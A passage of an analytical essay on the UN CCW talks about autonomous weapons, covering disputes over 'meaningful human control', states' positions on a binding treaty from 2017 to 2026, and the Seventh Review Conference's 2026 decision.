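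The example of the reflexive operator is a good argument against equating control with manual operation, but a weaker one against *meaningful* control, whose supporters also reject reflexive operation. ICRAC (2018), for example, wanted "active cognitive participation" in every attack and enough time to deliberate.

The choice of qualifier mattered at least as much as the choice of noun. The United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term with no fixed level, and that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate, as with defences against incoming missiles. "Minimum level of" implies a floor that no state may go below, so a government that accepts it has to discuss with others where the floor lies, whereas it can decide for itself what is appropriate. The United States opposed any new international standards in this area, arguing that technology would soon make them obsolete.

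Supporters of "meaningful human control" had difficulty explaining what it required. Musco Eklund (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compared definitions for the Swedish Defence Research Agency. She found common elements, including understanding of the weapon and its environment, predictability, and the ability to intervene. But the main participants still disagreed about whether operators must always be able to cancel an attack. She concluded that the concept was not yet precise enough to base regulation on, and warned against a version that was incompatible with uncontroversial weapons already in service.

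### Where governments put the human decision

The papers for the 2018 sessions placed the human role at different points in a weapon's life. The United States recommended considering all these points together, to make sure that a weapon carries out its commander's intentions. A US military directive of 2012 requires realistic testing, trained operators and clear controls. It also requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or request new instructions, because a ceasefire, for instance, might have begun by then.

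The United Kingdom also spread control over the weapon's whole life cycle, but was more specific about what commanders should limit. In *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response*, Moyes (2020) found in the British papers the idea that people can exert control by limiting a weapon's target profiles, where and how long it operates, and the number of times it may apply force. These factors do distinguish the Swedish shell from Davison's weapon. Moyes regretted that the United Kingdom combined this useful material with the claim that no new law was needed.

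France submitted a paper on human-machine interaction in August 2018 and developed its position in later papers. By 2021 it was calling for "sufficient human control" throughout development, deployment and use. People would always define the rules of engagement and a precise framework for the mission, and would make the critical decisions on the use of force. This approach relies mainly on control at stage 3, command, where officers decide in advance what the machine may do.

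Estonia and Finland wrote jointly about categories of autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for ICRAC, quote a formula in which the two delegations single out "the final interaction" between a person and the weapon before it delivers force. For a shell, that is the moment of firing. Estonia (2019) later argued that human control is a practical way to ensure that force is used lawfully, not a separate requirement of international law. The United States had said something similar, but Estonia also held that people must keep "ultimate control".

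The ICRC wanted human control during development and programming, at activation and during operation. Its reasons included ethical concerns beyond compliance with the law. In its April paper, excerpted by the Arms Control Association, the ICRC warned of a loss of human agency in decisions to use force, a diffusion of moral responsibility and a loss of human dignity. It wrote that these concerns might rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and might limit those that target objects where people's lives are also at risk.

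### Whether spreading control thins it out

Elke Schwarz, speaking for ICRAC in August, objected to counting the early stages as control. She said that neither a weapons review nor good design is "itself a form of human control". ICRAC wanted the Group to focus on the critical functions of selecting and attacking a target. Ideally, in every attack, a commander would have full awareness of the target area, take an active part in the decision, have time to deliberate, and be able to suspend the attack quickly.

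She described the danger that nobody controls the attack when each person controls only a part of it. Programmers can say that they met the specification, testers that the weapon passed, and the commander that it came with a certificate. Brazil had raised a related objection to the Dutch "wider loop" in November 2017. Amoroso and Tamburrini also found that approach too permissive, because it accepted control at the planning stage as enough.

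Gill replied in his summary that distributing control across the touch points "does not mean a dilution of responsibility", because accountability applies at each of them. This answers only half of the objection. Accountability determines who must answer for an attack, usually afterwards, but ICRAC was asking who could have prevented it. A state can discipline a programmer, a tester and a commander for the same strike even if none of them could have stopped it.

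The agreed text is likewise firmer on human responsibility than on intervention. The Group wrote that human responsibility for the use of force "must be retained", but that this "could" extend to intervening in a weapon's operation, and then only "to the extent possible or feasible". Annex III, which has firmer language on intervention, reports that delegations insisted on communication links with the weapon, "even if intermittent", and on an operator who can always intervene. The Swedish shell would not have met either demand, and neither became agreed text.

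ICRAC's conditions, by contrast, are too restrictive if taken literally. Requiring a means of suspending every attack would exclude ordinary artillery, because an unguided shell, like the Swedish munitions, cannot be recalled. But the crew of an ordinary gun choose the point of aim, while the Swedish munitions select a target within the circle. Amoroso and Tamburrini argued that any single formula for all weapons and all uses tends to be either too permissive or too restrictive. A short search of a small area that holds only enemy armour can do without a recall function. The case for supervision and a working abort becomes much stronger as the area grows or the search lengthens.

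### The wording of 2025 and 2026

The Group's drafts of 2025 and 2026 contain the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term that supporters of a treaty prefer, and "context-appropriate" keeps much of the flexibility the United States defended in 2018. Other governments had moved towards similar language. In 2024 the United Kingdom defined fully autonomous weapons partly by the absence of "context appropriate human involvement", and said no state should develop them. France (2024) wanted legal reviews, safeguards and training throughout the life cycle of the autonomous weapons it would not prohibit.

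The phrase alone sets no minimum standard, since a government can still decide what suits the context. The provisions in the December 2025 text on types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements give more specific standards for judging a commander's decisions. They cover what the sunrise slide left out and resemble the limits Moyes found in the British papers. The crew of the Swedish shell could cite its small search area and a munition that destroys itself if it finds nothing, while the commander who launched Davison's weapon would have much more to justify.

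## The dispute over a binding treaty

By August 2018, a majority of states at the talks wanted to negotiate a legally binding instrument, most likely a new CCW protocol. The Group recommended another year of discussion instead. In November 2026 the CCW parties agreed to develop an instrument, but they still did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

### Positions in November 2017

By the end of the November 2017 session, 22 states had called for a ban, according to the list Wareham compiled for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Pakistan was the first, in May 2013, and Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined during the session. The list also included Argentina, Egypt and Mexico, but none of the five permanent members of the Security Council.

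According to Acheson's *In pursuit of the unizonk* (2017), Panama wanted a ban before anyone developed the weapons, because powerful interests would make them harder to control later. Uganda warned that without a ban or a moratorium, states would develop and test the weapons, and asked where those tests were most likely to take place.

Venezuela spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries. The movement wanted a treaty to ban or restrict autonomous weapons, and a moratorium until states concluded one. Wareham inferred that most states now saw a need to move quickly to new law. That probably overstates the support, since a group statement can hide differences between members. India, a member of the movement, had warned the same session against rushing to regulate.

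France and Germany thought a ban premature and proposed a political declaration, to be followed by a code of conduct. The declaration would affirm that people should make the final decisions on the use of force and keep control over autonomous weapons. The two countries also proposed a group of technical experts to follow developments. The European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland supported the proposed declaration. Argentina, Brazil and Chile could accept a declaration as a step towards a treaty, but the Non-Aligned Movement insisted that it could not replace a treaty.

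The declaration would have created no legal obligations, which made it look like a natural compromise. But Russia opposed any concrete result, and "particularly" a declaration, according to Acheson. China rejected both the declaration and the code of conduct, and the United States supported neither a political nor a legal agreement at that time.

Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a ban. The British and American delegations said it was "too early". Israel cited the weapons' "futuristic nature" and disagreement about them, and wanted to proceed in small steps. Others argued that the Group did not yet know what it was discussing. China suggested that some delegates were talking about unicorns while others talked about zebras and donkeys, and Latvia warned against acting before states knew what they were acting on. Peru replied that the subject was not that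 complicated. Acheson argued that states could begin with a simple description of the weapon and refine it as they negotiated.

Supporters of a treaty answered the objection that it was too early by citing the CCW's early ban on blinding lasers, which shows that states need not wait for a weapon to appear on the battlefield. The precedent is a weaker answer to Latvia's objection, because a blinding laser is a particular kind of weapon with a particular effect, while engineers can add autonomous targeting to many kinds of weapon, including missile defences that governments intend to keep. Negotiators would have to decide which of these weapons to cover, but they could do so during negotiations, and waiting would make the decision harder if Panama was right about vested interests.

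Opponents could also ask how anyone would enforce a ban. Two of the experts Gill had invited thought states could verify compliance much as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in cooperation with industry.

### What China joined in 2018

By the end of August 2018 the number had risen to 26, according to Surber's *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues*. The additions were Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti. The two lists count slightly different things, because Wareham included states that wanted a ban and Surber included states that demanded a binding instrument, which might only regulate the weapons.

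China was the most surprising addition because it had opposed even a declaration nine months earlier. In November 2017, however, it had suggested that states look further into whether existing IHL was sufficient, a question the United States thought premature.

Surber listed China only "with regards to 'fully' autonomous weapons". China's call also covered only the use of such weapons, so states could still have developed them. How much it would have prohibited depends on what "fully" means. If a weapon is not fully autonomous when an operator can supervise it or cancel its attack, a government could support this treaty and keep most of the weapons its armed forces are likely to want.

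Support for a treaty extended beyond the 26 states. Acheson (2018) reported in *New law needed now* that, during the August debate, the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group called for negotiations, as did many of their members individually.

### Four options and two mandates

The agreed part of the Group's 2018 report sets out four options:

- A legally binding instrument, with prohibitions and regulations. One proposal was for a mandate to negotiate a treaty ensuring human control over the critical functions.
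- A political declaration of principles, such as the need for human control and accountability, with provisions on transparency and technology review.
- Further work on human-machine interaction and on applying existing law. States would identify practical measures and best practices, and share information, including on weapons reviews.
- No further legal measures, because IHL already applies in full.

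The GGE on LAWS added that the options were "not necessarily mutually exclusive". States could combine the first three by issuing a declaration and comparing their weapons reviews while they negotiated a treaty. But the fourth option, that no further legal measures were needed, conflicted with a treaty, and a government that held this view had a strong reason to block treaty negotiations.

Delegations also disagreed about what the Group should do in 2019. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that it "negotiate a legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions". Germany wanted to keep the existing mandate and its ten days of meetings, and to add "a focus on exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document".

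The proposal from Austria, Brazil and Chile called for a binding treaty but left much of its content open. It did not mention a ban, so states that preferred regulation could also support it. It focused on the control people must keep, which allowed negotiations to begin without a finished definition of the weapon. But the United States objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" and to any new international standard on autonomous weapons.

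Germany's proposal left the legal form open. The outcome document could have been the Franco-German declaration, a guide to good practice or the outline of a treaty. The Group would only have had to agree on the options, not write the document. A government could have accepted this mandate without committing itself to any new rule, but the mandate would have made it harder for the talks to end 2019 with only a recommendation to continue.

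### The last night of the August session

On Wednesday 29 August, most of the states that spoke asked for a mandate to negotiate. The United States and Russia said they would reject one. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* dates the first draft of the conclusions to the same day, and further drafts followed on Thursday and Friday. On Thursday some delegations proposed so many changes that they "essentially rewrote the document" (Acheson 2018, *Effectuating our intention*).

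The Friday meeting ran eight hours over. It ended shortly after 1 a.m. on Saturday, 1 September, according to Surber and UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*. The Group had not agreed on a treaty or a declaration. It recommended ten more days of meetings in 2019 under the existing mandate, without Germany's addition.

Because decisions required consensus, a majority that wanted stronger action got only a renewal. The United States or Russia alone could block a negotiating mandate, and any state that disliked the German text could block that too. Supporters of a treaty could have blocked the renewal in return, but they would have lost the forum in which they were pressing their case. Their opponents had much less to lose if the talks stopped, so they could hold out.

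The Independent's *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* also names South Korea, Israel and Australia. Surber names the same five states but distinguishes their reasons. Australia, Israel, South Korea and the United States opposed immediate legal or political restraints, and some of them argued that states first needed a common understanding of human control or of the weapons. Russia insisted on its own definition, which made agreement harder. Klare (2018), in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*, holds the United States and Russia responsible.

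The official report attributes the objections only to "some delegations". The press accounts do not establish how many governments were really opposed, because once one state has made clear it will block a proposal, others that dislike it can keep quiet.

### Delay or groundwork

The CCW parties made the final decision on the Group's 2019 work at their November 2018 meeting. They renewed its discussion mandate but gave it seven days instead of the recommended ten. At least one delegation had asked in August for only five. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of Macedonia succeeded Gill as chair.

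Campaigners had wanted states to finish negotiating a protocol by the end of 2019, and they saw the 2018 outcome as another delay. Stop Killer Robots blamed the consensus rule for states agreeing only to continue exploring "options". Acheson (2018), in *Mind the downward spiral*, called the outcome a frustrating end to the fifth year of work.

Gill had argued since 2017 that states needed to understand the technology and develop a shared vocabulary before they chose a policy. In his summary of the 2018 sessions, he wrote that delegations valued the Possible Guiding Principles as an "early harvest" that they could update as the work continued and that might help policymakers outside the CCW. The agreed text similarly describes the work on principles, characterization and human-machine interaction as "useful building blocks".

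Gill's approach produced text that later negotiators could use, and a more ambitious agenda would have met the same veto. But his approach relied on the hope that better understanding would bring governments closer together, and there was little sign in August that they were moving closer on the treaty itself. Surber, who was not campaigning for either side, thought that supporters of a ban and those who wanted more discussion were delivering "monologues that do not intersect". The campaigners were right that more discussion alone was unlikely to change the American or Russian position.

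### From elements to an instrument

In November 2023 the parties gave the Group a more definite task, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This closely resembles the middle option of five years earlier, an amended mandate to compile "elements for an outcome document", which appeared in Gill's 2018 summary.

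Frustrated treaty supporters also turned to the United Nations General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 with 164 votes in favour, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York in 2025. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) describes these as informal talks open to non-governmental organisations. A third resolution won 156 votes in November 2025.

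On 29 October 2026 the First Committee went further and called on the CCW parties to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The United States had not been among the three opponents in 2024.

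These votes could not compel the CCW to act, and its Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with proposals that were far apart:

| Proposal or decision | What the Group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
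| Proposal for a protocol by 2028 | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument, its legal nature left open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. These arguments are better than the claim that it was too early for a treaty, which has become hard to defend. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) cites growing reports that armed forces are already using autonomous weapons. But a government can abandon a non-binding commitment more easily than a treaty when it becomes inconvenient.

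By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructs what happened to the proposal for a protocol by 2028. He favours a treaty and relies partly on delegates' accounts of the closed meetings, but he follows the changes in wording closely.

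Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had also appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the text called for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. That evening The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

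Treaty supporters gave up the promise of a protocol during the night. At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

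Under the decision of 21 November, the Group will specify how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, and will consider whether the law needs further development. It must also recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2023 mandate because the Group must now write an instrument, not only its elements. However, both the text and the recommendation require consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a protocol again in 2028.

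The ICRC called the decision a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. It said the prohibition on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was dropped from the Group's report of September 2026. Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would now have to pursue it outside the CCW.

The case for staying in the CCW is that a treaty made elsewhere might leave out the countries most likely to build these weapons. Japan's government argued in 2024 that effective rules needed states with advanced technology to take part. Yet consensus does not guarantee that they will. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, and by May 2026 only 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers, as 日本時事新聞 notes. Russia and the United States could therefore let others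 adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and decline to join it. By blocking negotiations, they prevent the CCW from setting a legal standard for the states that want one.
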